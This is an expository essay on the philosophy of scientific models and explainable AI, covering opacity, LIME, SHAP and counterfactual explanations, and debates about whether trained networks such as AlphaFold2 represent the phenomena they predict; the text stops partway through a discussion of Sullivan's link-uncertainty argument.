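# Philosophy of Scientific Models and the Explanation of Opaque Neural Networks

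## Networks, explanation methods and the two modelling relations

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks classify photographs, diagnose diseases from medical records and predict how proteins fold. Even the engineers who built a network often cannot say why it gave a particular output for a particular input. A branch of computer science called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, has developed that aims to find these reasons.

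Since about 2019, some philosophers of science have approached the same difficulty through an older subject, the use of models in science. A model, in their sense, is something people study to learn about something else, called its target. It can be a set of equations, a computer program or a wooden hull in a towing tank. Most scientific models misrepresent their targets in some way. Philosophers call a misrepresentation an idealization when it is deliberate and helps the model serve its purpose, as when a physicist treats a slope as frictionless.

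Scientists usually want a model to give them understanding, which is more than a correct answer. Someone with explanatory understanding of why a bridge fell grasps an explanation and can use it, for instance to say what would have kept the bridge up. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) also discusses objectual understanding, the grasp of a whole subject matter and of the connections within it, which may be merely statistical.

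### What a network computes

A network is built from units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. For example, the first layer might take in the pixel values of a photograph, and the last might output a probability that the photograph shows a melanoma. The engineers choose the number of units and the connections between them, but not the weights.

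Training sets the network's weights without anyone writing down a rule about melanomas. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The engineers collect examples with known right answers and pick a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the right answer (the squared difference is a common choice). An algorithm called gradient descent starts from an initial set of weights, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the average loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. The engineers then try the finished network on a test set of examples that weren't used in training.

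The number of weights in a neural network quickly becomes unmanageable. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell 2017) describes a toy network of a few dozen neurons, trained to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even this network had hundreds of weights. Buijsman and Durán say that a typical network has millions and the largest have trillions.

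### Opacity

The standard definition of opacity comes from a debate about computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for judging the results. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being he or she is.

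Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time, and it depends on what counts as relevant, which Humphreys lets vary with the process. One reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step before accepting the theorem, while another finds the step too trivial to matter. What counts as relevant is important for neural networks because anyone who has the file can look up every weight. If the individual weights were the relevant elements, a network would hardly be opaque. But people don't know what the weights do together, that is, which patterns in the input produce the output and whether those patterns have anything to do with what the network predicts. Stein and Raidl call this lack of knowledge prediction opacity. They distinguish it from learning opacity, the lack of understanding of how the weights changed during training. The philosophical work on explanation methods deals almost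 entirely with prediction opacity.

Philosophers disagree about the source of opacity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts that follow Humphreys trace opacity to a person's limitations, such as missing skill or the bounds of human cognition, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has a different origin.

In a much-cited 2016 paper, *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity. Some systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret. Others are opaque to people who lack the technical training to read them, and some are so complex that they are opaque even to the experts who built them. Disclosure removes the first kind of opacity and education the second, but neither does much about the third, which is the kind that concerns philosophers of models. The blog post *On Epistemic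 Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that this kind is also the closest to Humphreys's notion.

### LIME and other post-hoc methods

A post-hoc method explains a network after training and leaves the network as it is. Three letters help to keep the parties apart. Let *f* be the true relation between inputs and outcomes in the world, for example between the look of a mole and whether it is cancerous. Let *h* be the trained network, and let *g* be an explanation model, a simpler model that somebody builds to show how *h* behaves. (The computer scientists' own papers mostly write *f* for the network, which invites confusion.)

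LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the example philosophers reach for most readily. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, using nothing but the classifier's inputs and outputs. To explain the output for one case *x*, it goes through these steps:

1. Describe the case in parts a reader can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
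2. Perturb it: make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed or greyed out.
3. Query the network for its score on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that near copies count for much and distant ones for little.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a handful of the parts.

The weights in the fitted linear model are the explanation. A positive weight on a word means that the word's presence pushed the score up in the neighbourhood of this case. Written as one formula, with *h* for the network, LIME returns

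ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(h, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here G is the family of candidate explanation models and πₓ measures closeness to *x*. L measures how badly *g* matches *h* near *x*. It is the sum, over every altered copy *z*, of the squared gap between the two scores multiplied by πₓ(z). Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite when *g* uses more than K parts, where K is the number a reader can cope with, so the formula depends on the reader as well as the network.

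Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. An explanation in terms of patches can't show that a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, since no patch carries the tone. And if *h* bends sharply even close to *x*, no straight-line model will match it. They also tested LIME on simple classifiers trained to use at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features it should find. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME works for simple classifiers, but weaker evidence that it works for deep networks, where nobody has the true list of features to compare with.

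SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a game-theoretic method for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, treats the input features as the players. SHAP reveals an input's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the network's expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The contributions add up to the difference between the network's output for that input and its average output.

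Saliency maps are an explanation method for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score, which measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. They displayed the result as a picture in which the influential regions stand out.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it had they earned £45,000. To find such an explanation, they hold the network's weights fixed and search for the nearest input that yields the desired output.

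Lundberg and Lee introduced the term "explanation model" and propose treating *any* explanation of a prediction as a model. This fits LIME and SHAP literally, since both produce a linear function, but it fits counterfactuals loosely at best. A counterfactual gives the network's output at two points and approximates nothing in between, so it cannot be wrong about those points, but it can still mislead readers about the network's behaviour elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves an applicant's race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part in the decision.

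### A worked example

Suppose a bank's network scores loan applicants on two inputs, income x₁ and repayment record x₂, each scaled from 0 to 1, and has in effect learned to compute their product, h = x₁·x₂. An applicant with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5 gets a score of 0.40 and wants to know why.

The original LIME switches parts of an input on and off. With two continuous inputs it is easier to nudge the numbers up and down instead, and the principle stays the same. Call the nudges d₁ and d₂. Multiplying out gives the network's score exactly:

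h = 0.40 + 0.5·d₁ + 0.8·d₂ + d₁·d₂

If the nudges are symmetric around zero and independent of each other, the last term averages out to nothing and correlates with neither d₁ nor d₂. The best linear fit therefore drops it and keeps everything else:

g = 0.40 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.8) + 0.8(x₂ − 0.5)

Near this applicant, a small improvement in the repayment record raises the score more than an equal improvement in income. How reliable this comparison is depends on the distance from the applicant.

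| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | Network h | Explanation model g |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.02 | −0.22 |

The columns always differ by d₁·d₂, the term omitted from the fit. The difference is 0.01 for the neighbour and 0.24 for the distant applicant, whom *g* gives a negative score that the network could never produce. Wachter and colleagues were describing this kind of error when they said that local approximations may be arbitrarily bad for other inputs.

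The other methods give different results for the same applicant. The gradient behind a saliency map is (0.5, 0.8), which agrees with LIME. SHAP values also depend on the other applicants. If the two inputs vary independently among them and each averages 0.5, the average score is 0.25. SHAP then attributes the whole difference of 0.15 to income and nothing to the repayment record, because this applicant's record is exactly average. If the bank lends at a score of 0.5 and both inputs have the same spread, the nearest counterfactual is a repayment record of 0.625 with income unchanged. It is therefore true of *h* that the repayment record has the steeper slope, contributes nothing by SHAP's measure, and is the input to improve. Because the methods measure different things, a report that the record is or is not "important" means little unless one knows what was measured.

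### Two relations, and the words that blur them

Every calculation in the example compared *g* with *h*, or *h* with itself. None used data on whether borrowers repaid their loans, so the results would have been the same if the bank's network were worthless at picking out good borrowers. Whether *h* models *f* and whether *g* models *h* are therefore separate questions. Checking the network's reliability, which is the match between *h* and *f*, requires outcomes from the world, while checking the explanation's faithfulness, which is the match between *g* and *h*, requires only more queries to the network.

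An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that *g* can be a good model of *h* even when *h* is a poor model of the world. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students said they trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible basis for the predictions rose from 12 to 25. Because *g* modelled *h* well, it exposed *h* as a poor model of the difference between wolves and huskies. But this conclusion also depended on the students already knowing that snow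 in the background doesn't make an animal a wolf.

A good test score does not settle how *h* relates to *f* either. Another classifier in the same paper classified newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 94 per cent accuracy on the test set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on web pages about the two subjects that Ribeiro and colleagues collected separately.

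The word "model" makes it easy to confuse the two modelling relations. In machine learning it means any function fitted to data, whether or not the function stands for anything, while in philosophy a model has a target. Stein and Raidl avoid the word for this reason and use "prediction function" instead. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, add that philosophers use "model" sometimes for the network and sometimes for the explanation model, which is itself a model of the network.

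"Representation" has at least three uses. For Ribeiro and colleagues, an interpretable representation is a format, a list of ones and zeros marking which words are present. Engineers use "internal representations" for patterns of activation inside a network that carry information. Scientific representation is the relation that entitles people to draw conclusions about a target from its model. When Buijsman and Durán write that networks outside neuroscience contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, they mean that no part of the network stands for temperature or mass as a symbol in an equation does. Such a network could still have many internal representations in the engineers' sense.

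The word "explanation" is ambiguous in the same way. Buijsman and Durán report a distinction between explaining the process that led to an output and explaining the phenomenon the output is about. Even if LIME explains the network and the network is accurate about skin cancer, it does not follow that LIME helps to explain skin cancer. The first premise concerns *g* and *h*, and the second concerns *h* and *f*. The conclusion concerns *g* and *f*, which requires further evidence about what in the world the network tracks.

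### Where the philosophers stand

The best-known attempt to bring research from other fields into XAI is a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Tim Miller, *Explanation in artificial intelligence*. Miller urged the field to study how people explain things to one another, including which causes they select, how they present them and what they accept. Philosophers writing about models ask a more basic question, whether a method such as LIME produces explanations at all, whoever receives them. Knoks and Raleigh describe this as a debate about the viability of the whole XAI project. On their account, the philosopher Juan Durán accuses XAI of confusing the structure of an explanation with the act of giving one to an audience, and they think the charge fits Miller. They also doubt that laypeople's reports could show when a simplification has gone too far. An explanation can satisfy everyone who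 hears it and still be false of the network, although the two questions are not completely separate, since LIME's own formula includes a term for what the reader can take in.

Knoks and Raleigh arrange the positions on a line from optimists to pessimists. They put Andrés Páez and Will Fleisher at the optimistic end. Páez holds that an explanation has to be true and that simplified models of a network never quite are, but he thinks they can give objectual understanding of it, much as Newtonian physics, though strictly false, helps an engineer study a collapsed bridge. Fleisher likens LIME to the idealized models of science and sees no objection in principle to imperfect ones. Emily Sullivan comes next. She mainly asks whether a network can help people understand the phenomenon it models, and she answers that opacity does not prevent this as long as evidence ties what the network has found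 to the world. Durán is more doubtful. He holds that post-hoc methods typically deliver classifications, and he compares them with Ptolemy's astronomy, which modelled the backward motion of the planets without giving knowledge of why it occurs. Two papers on medicine, one by Durán with Karin Jongsma and one by Boris Babic and colleagues, are at the pessimistic end. Both recommend trusting networks for their proven reliability and warn that post-hoc explanations may produce only a feeling of understanding.

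The line is a useful guide, but it conflates the two relations. Sullivan's question is mostly about the relation between *h* and *f*, while Páez and Fleisher write about the relation between *g* and *h*, so one could be optimistic about either and pessimistic about the other. Knoks and Raleigh give much the same warning. They see no reason in principle why a simplified model of a network could not give some genuine understanding, and they grant the pessimists that a good track record is sometimes enough for trust. But they worry about a difference between networks and the usual targets of science. An economist who simplifies a market chooses what to leave out and has some idea of when the omission will matter. In the loan example, we can also see the omitted term, d₁·d₂, but nobody can write down the omitted term for a real network.

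## Whether a trained network represents the phenomenon it predicts

Philosophers disagree about whether a network that reliably predicts a phenomenon also represents it. Many hold that people can learn about the world from a model only if the model represents its target. If they are right, and a network that detects melanoma does not represent melanomas, dermatologists would learn nothing about skin cancer from even a complete account of how the network works.

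Scientific representation is meant to justify reasoning from a model to its target. This reasoning is called surrogative inference because the model stands in for the target. An engineer makes such an inference when she measures the drag on a wooden model hull in a towing tank and uses it to work out the drag on a full-sized ship.

A model can represent its target and still get it wrong. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, points out that every misrepresentation is also a representation, since it must misrepresent something. Scientists do not always distinguish representing a target from representing it accurately. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) define a scientific model as a conceptual representation of a phenomenon, but a paragraph later deny that scientific or statistical models claim to represent reality.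 The two statements are consistent only if the second means that models do not claim to be exact copies of reality.

### What makes a model represent its target

The main accounts of representation are easiest to compare on a simple case. Physicists describe a weight bobbing on a spring with the equation

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0

Here x is the weight's distance from its resting position, x′ and x″ are its velocity and acceleration, γ measures the friction, and ω determines how fast the weight oscillates.

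Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, divides the accounts into substantive and deflationary ones. On a substantive account, some relation between model and target explains why surrogative inferences work. For Ronald Giere and Michael Weisberg, this relation is similarity in the respects that matter to the person using the model. Weisberg turns similarity into a score that rises with the features model and target share and falls with the features only one of them has, each weighted by its importance. He also requires an assignment, which specifies how parts of the model correspond to parts of the target. For Bas van Fraassen, the relation is a match of structure. On his account, the equation's solution, a series of numbers, represents the weight's motion if someone uses it to do so and the relations among the numbers mirror those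 among the measured positions.

Other substantive accounts begin with denotation, the relation between a name and its bearer. R. I. G. Hughes's version, DDI, consists of denotation, demonstration and interpretation. A physicist lets x denote the weight's position, demonstrates mathematically that the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−γt), and interprets this result as a claim about the real spring. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's account, DEKI, is named after denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. A model denotes a target and exemplifies some of its own properties, a key converts these into other properties, and the user imputes the converted properties to the target. A map's scale is one such key, since it converts centimetres on paper into kilometres on the ground.

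Deflationary accounts do without any such relation. Mauricio Suárez's inferential conception requires only that people direct the model at a target and that competent, informed users can draw specific inferences about the target from it. Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord (2022) ask for more. In their definition, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified surrogative consequences that answer questions about the target. As Kieval explains their view, scientists justify such a consequence by securing five entitlements:

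- Derivation: they can get a result out of the model, such as the shrinking of the swings, and pass from it to a conclusion about the target.
- Characterization: they can interpret the model's elements in the light of what they know about the target, for example γ as friction.
- Relevance: the model, under that interpretation, can answer the question they are asking, given how much idealization they will tolerate.
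- Measurement: they have sound ways of measuring the quantities and fixing the parameters, which they can't do without knowing what the parameters stand for.
- No defeaters: no fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it.

Some philosophers doubt that any general account of representation will succeed. *Bottoms Up* (2022), a paper on models in particle physics, cites Tarja Knuuttila and Paul Teller for this doubt and adds that, in a sense, anything can stand for anything if somebody chooses it to. In that sense, a network would represent melanomas if someone simply stipulated that it did. A salt cellar can stand for a ship in the same way, but it doesn't justify any conclusion about the ship's drag. The dispute about networks concerns what grounds they provide for conclusions about the phenomena they predict.

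### Whether the parts of a network have meanings

Kieval traces the doubts about networks to a 2022 argument by the philosopher Florian Boge. Boge argues that people can use a model to understand the mechanisms behind some data only if the model's elements have enough conceptual content to make those mechanisms intelligible. In a network, the elements that could have such content are the weights, the constants and the activations of the units. But a training algorithm adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the loss, and scientists generally assign no meaning to any of these elements. A network by itself therefore lacks the conceptual content people need to reason from it to mechanisms in the world.

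Boge contrasts the oscillator equation with a tiny network. The same equation approximately describes other things too, such as the changing concentration of a chemical or size of a population, and with each new target the symbols take on new meanings together. His network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and it computes the "exclusive or": the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. One set of weights that does this is

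u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

u₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = u₁ − 2u₂

For the inputs 1 and 0, the hidden units have the values 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For the inputs 1 and 1, they have the values 2 and 1, and the output is 0. The inputs might be the truth values of two sentences or the states of two diodes in a circuit, and the meaning of the output depends on which they are. According to Boge, the hidden units and weights acquire no meaning in either case, because the network works just as well if they have none.

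In a network this small, however, anyone can see that u₂ is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and can call it the "both" unit. Boge considers the same objection for large networks. Researchers have associated units in image networks with edges or hues, which might suggest that a trained network contains its own model. He replies that models are devices used by conscious agents, which networks are not, and that the internal model therefore does not exist unless scientists construct it. But if so, the network lacks content only because of what scientists have done so far, and they could change that by finding out what the units respond to. Boge (2024) later proposed that networks develop "functional concept proxies", substructures that sometimes give a network the kind of abilities that people get from concepts.

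Finding out what the units respond to is difficult. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) reviews the methods computer scientists use to look for concepts in hidden layers. Räz found evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but judged that people's ability to identify those concepts is severely limited.

Duede thinks that much of the confusion comes from two conceptions of representation. The functional conception, common in neuroscience and AI research, covers what engineers call internal representations. These count as representations because they affect behaviour or help to achieve a goal, and networks obviously have them. On the relational conception, a representation stands for a target. Duede argues that networks represent in this sense too, because people take the input and output layers to denote states of a particular system.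 For example, the input layer might denote a basketball player's height and weight, and the output layer the player's points per game.

A network passes this test, but that proves little, because a printed table of heights, weights and points would pass it too. Duede's harder question is how fine-grained the representation is, meaning how many of the network's parts someone could interpret in terms of the target. In a linear regression, nearly every term has such an interpretation. Materials scientists have made similar claims for networks. Jha and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat that a compound releases or absorbs when it forms from its elements. They observed that activations in the first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded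 that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain.

Duede objects that this reading presupposes its conclusion. Each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer, but that does not show that any layer represents something in chemistry. He compares the layers to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. Information about the orchard may survive in the photograph, but the photograph represents the painting. He also rejects the suggestion that the content is spread across the whole network. If every unit helps represent every content, then adding one training example or retraining the network changes what each unit contributes, so there is no reason to expect a unit to have a stable meaning.

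These arguments remove reasons to believe that a network's parts have meanings, but they do not show that the parts have none, and Duede does not claim this. He concludes that scientists are at most justified in treating networks as highly idealized models, comparable to a lattice gas. A lattice gas is a set of points on a flat grid that change in discrete time steps. It reproduces large-scale patterns in fluid flow, although no fluid has this structure.

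The comparison with a lattice gas is doubtful. A physicist who models a fluid on a grid knows what a grid point stands for and knows that the grid misrepresents the fluid. Nobody knows what a given weight in a network stands for, so nobody has deliberately misrepresented anything with it. Boge (2022) distinguishes models that rest on unrealistic assumptions from models with elements that have no content at all, and thinks that only a lack of content directly threatens understanding. Duede himself notes that the lattice gas belongs to a family that philosophers call minimal models, which explain the behaviour of a broad class of systems, whereas networks tend to fail outside the distribution of their training data.

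### The comparison with toy models

Emily Sullivan accepts that networks are very unlike the things they predict. In *Do Machine Learning Models Represent Their Targets?* (2023), she rejects what she calls the "ML representation hypothesis", which states that complex or opaque machine learning models fail to enable understanding of real phenomena because they are not similar to their targets and therefore do not represent them. She disputes both the inference from dissimilarity to a lack of representation and the inference from a lack of representation to a lack of understanding.

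Her evidence comes from toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealized but still refer to something real. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation on a checkerboard. Each piece moves if less than a certain share of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model has no moving costs, no limits on who can move to an empty square, and no institutional racism, so it doesn't resemble any actual city. Many philosophers still think people learn something about segregation from it.

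The first inference, from dissimilarity to a failure of representation, does not hold on the interpretative view that Sullivan takes from James Nguyen. On this view, a toy model represents its target if an interpretative function, or key, turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. The key also weakens the claims. Segregation is inevitable on Schelling's board, for example, but the key turns this into the claim that a city whose residents have a weak preference about their neighbours' race is *susceptible* to segregation.

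Sullivan applies this to a melanoma classifier that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017. The classifier takes images resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and Tamir and Shech (2022) had suggested that such processing makes the data less like real moles and so undermines representation. Sullivan answers with Nguyen's example of a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama. It looks less like him than an ordinary photograph does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from both. A key for resized images would likewise let people use the classifier to draw conclusions about real moles.

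This is a good answer to Tamir and Shech, but it concerns the network's input. The person who inverted the photograph knows how to undo the inversion, but nobody has a comparable key for what happens between a network's first and last layers. Sullivan proposes two keys for these layers. The first is an explanation method such as SHAP, which converts the weights into features people can understand. The second connects these features to the disease, for instance by linking a certain pattern of pigment to possible melanoma. She allows that some lower-level parts of the network may represent nothing, as long as people can interpret the high-level facts about it. She also admits that the second key may be unknown in a given case.

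The first step in Sullivan's proposal relies on an explanation model *g*, whose faithfulness to *h* is a separate question. The second relies on knowledge about moles that the network does not provide. A scientist who has both the explanation model and this knowledge can use the network to reason about melanomas. The proposal shows that a network can represent its target, given a key, but leaves open how many networks in use do so.

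Her second argument does not depend on any theory of representation. Even people who think representation requires similarity accept that idealized models can help show how a phenomenon could come about. She argues that networks can do this too, but that link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, keeps them from doing more. In the 2022 conference abstract of *Do Machine Learning Models Represent their Targets?*, she went further, saying that a strong case could be made that networks "accurately represent" their targets. In the published article, she drops "accurately" from that claim and offers the second argument to readers who don't accept the first.

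Scientists have also adopted the comparison. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) accepts machine learning models as toy models as long as they facilitate genuine scientific inquiry. That condition concerns how physicists use a network, so a network could meet it by leading physicists to a fruitful experiment, even if it represents nothing.

### Kieval's dilemma

Kieval agrees with Sullivan that interpretation matters, but argues that scientists who work with networks do not interpret them. His argument concerns generic networks, which are standard architectures that scientists apply to a problem with little regard for what they know about the problem. He sets aside neuroscience, where researchers do compare the layers of a network with stages of processing in the brain.

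He argues that, on any substantive account, generic networks do not represent what they predict, because all these accounts require users to divide a model into parts and map the parts to features of the target. He says nobody does this with a generic network, and nobody has to, because the network predicts by calculation alone.

Kieval argues that the size of networks does not explain their lack of a mapping, because a linear model can also be too large for anyone to grasp and yet remain interpretable. Each of its coefficients specifies how the prediction changes when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. In a network, the units often respond to mixtures of unrelated features, and nested layers of non-linear functions prevent anyone from giving single weights a meaning.

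Kieval then considers the deflationary accounts. A scientist with a generic network uses what he calls the bare form of surrogative inference, which moves from the model's output P to a conclusion C. Of the five entitlements, choices about data and architecture can secure relevance and measurement. Derivation is trivial because the network's output is already the conclusion. Characterization is missing because nobody has interpreted the network's elements. If all five are necessary, as Khalifa and colleagues hold, generic networks don't represent their targets on these accounts either. Their predictions still have content, just as a printed forecast represents tomorrow's weather whether or not the machine that produced it represents anything.

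Suárez's conception could count trained networks as representations. He cares that models let people draw inferences, and one could read him as leaving open how they do it. Kieval is wary of this solution because it sets too low a bar for representation. An arthritic knee that reliably aches before rain also supports inference in this minimal sense, but few people would call the knee a scientific representation of the weather. The choice is then between denying that a large class of successful scientific tools are representations and stretching the concept until it is nearly trivial.

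Kieval's solution draws on how scientists design networks. Every architecture favours some functions over others, a tendency engineers call inductive bias. When scientists choose an architecture based on what they know about the target, they build some of that knowledge into the limits on what the network can learn. Kieval calls this *indirect characterization*. The fit between the architecture and background theory gives scientists some reason to think that the trained network tracks real structure in the target, even though nobody interprets the individual weights and later evidence could overturn that reason. He thinks this is enough to support the minimal form of inference on a deflationary account.

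### AlphaFold2 and the triangle inequality

Kieval's example is AlphaFold2, the network from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. He describes its architecture as requiring the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. For any three amino acids A, B and C, this means

d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C)

because the direct route from A to C cannot be longer than the route through B.

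A chain of 100 amino acids, each treated as a point, has 4,950 pairwise distances. A generic network with one output for each pair could return any combination of numbers. It might put A and B 5 ångströms apart, B and C 4, and A and C 12, which is impossible for three points in space. The distances must be consistent for every one of the chain's 161,700 triples. The chain's shape has only 294 degrees of freedom, three coordinates for each point minus six for moving and turning the whole chain, so the distances depend heavily on one another. A generic network would have to learn this dependence from examples, while an architecture that respects geometry has some of it built in.

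The constraint is looser than Kieval's description suggests. In their 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, Jumper and colleagues cite the triangle inequality as a reason for organising some of the network's internal calculations around triples of amino acids. This encourages consistent distances at that stage but does not force them. AlphaFold2 later outputs coordinates for the atoms, and distances between points in space always obey the inequality.

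Even a strict version of the constraint would allow many wrong answers. Five points that are all 5 ångströms from one another satisfy every triangle inequality, but three-dimensional space allows at most four such points. A protein and its mirror image have exactly the same internal distances, so the inequality can't distinguish them, and many other wrong shapes satisfy it too. The inequality holds for any set of objects, including beads in a jar, so it doesn't explain why a particular chain folds as it does. It gives scientists a reason to trust that the network's answers are possible shapes, but they need other evidence to conclude that the network has learned anything about folding. Kieval mentions the inequality only as an example of AlphaFold2's constraints, but each of the others also raises the question of whether it shows that the network has learned about folding.

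A constraint on what a network can learn is therefore weak evidence of what it did learn. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that networks that generalise well from correctly labelled data can also fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks must have memorised the examples. The architecture permitted both outcomes, and which one occurred depended on the data. A more specialised architecture permits fewer outcomes, but how many fewer depends on the constraint.

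The converse case is also a problem for Kieval. Suppose that a generic network, trained on the same proteins, ended up computing exactly the same function as AlphaFold2. This is possible in principle, since a large enough generic network can approximate any continuous function. The two networks would make the same predictions, but only AlphaFold2 would have the indirect characterization. Kieval can reply that on a deflationary account representation depends on how scientists justify their inferences, and that the designers of AlphaFold2 have a justification that users of the generic network lack. This reply is consistent, but it makes representation depend on the network's history and its users' knowledge, so two networks with the same behaviour could differ in whether they represent proteins.

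Kieval also wavers between two claims. He writes that networks function as scientific representations *only* when scientists build theoretical knowledge into them, but then that generic networks merely offer "weaker warrant". The second claim is easier to defend, and it implies that a generic network that has passed demanding tests could deserve more confidence than an untested theory-based one.

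Tests on the trained network are a more direct way to learn what it uses. Boge describes a study by Chang and colleagues (2018), who trained a network to recognise the traces of a hypothetical new particle. They reweighted the data so that one quantity, such as the particle's mass, had a flat distribution and so carried no information, then measured how far the network's performance fell. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer discriminate once the mass information was removed. For another, it was reduced to guessing only after they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly apart. Kieval objects that interpretability methods in general show what information a network uses without giving people a representation they can reason with. He is right that the methods don't provide such a representation by themselves. But his own proposal needs this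 kind of evidence, because scientists can infer from the architecture what the network could have learned but need tests to help determine what it did learn.

Predictive success might also be evidence of representation. According to the no miracles argument, which philosophers have long debated, the approximate truth of scientific theories best explains their success in prediction. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that a variant applies to systems such as AlphaFold2. Their success would then be a reason to think that they accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. The argument is only as strong as the case against other explanations. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined also did well on its test set, and the best explanation was that it used message headers. Success on proteins unlike any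 in the training data would be better evidence, because such shortcuts should fail there.

A successful network may track quantities that differ from the ones scientists use. Freeborn argues that networks often contain internal models that capture real regularities and connect to the target in stable ways, but that the variables in these models tend not to match the natural variables of the domain. He counts this as a fragmented kind of understanding on the network's part. Boge could hardly accept that, since he holds that only conscious agents have models. Such fragmented understanding also gives scientists little to work with. Boge opens his 2024 paper with a January 2020 remark by a staff member of Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins. The staff member wrote that AlphaFold, then in its first version, had made it easier to predict a protein's structure from its sequence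 but had not directly increased anyone's understanding of how the two are related.

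## Understanding a phenomenon through a network nobody can read

The Foldit staff member's remark about AlphaFold is an example of the common complaint that scientists who use networks gain predictions but no understanding. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that opacity is not the main reason for this, though it may seem to be. She agrees that opacity makes it hard to explain the network itself, but thinks people can often use an opaque network to understand the phenomenon.

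Her argument relies on the distinction between a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way something could come about, and a how-actually explanation, which describes the way it does. An archaeologist who shows that forty people with ropes and a sledge can drag a large stone uphill has explained how the builders of a monument could have moved it. To explain how they actually moved it, she needs evidence such as the remains of a sledge.

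### Sullivan's argument

The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. People can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing how the model is implemented, as long as they know at a high level what it does.
2. Developers know this much about a trained network. They know how they trained and tested it, and tools such as saliency maps indicate which features its outputs depend on.
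3. The opacity that remains therefore does not by itself prevent people from understanding the phenomenon.
4. A model that identifies a possible cause or dependency gives a how-possibly explanation. For a how-actually explanation, scientists also need evidence that this cause or dependency operates in the real phenomenon.
5. Equally opaque networks give people different amounts of understanding, and the differences follow the amount of such evidence.
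6. What mainly limits understanding is therefore link uncertainty, the lack of such evidence.

Sullivan supports premise 1 with the example of a climate model that has to compute factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Programmers can write this step in several ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one they chose. But she accepts that people could explain very little with a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs.

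Schelling's checkerboard is her main example of link uncertainty. In the version she describes, a piece moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are like it, so a piece with eight neighbours stays if three are like it and moves if only two are. The board ends up segregated even though every piece tolerates being in a minority.

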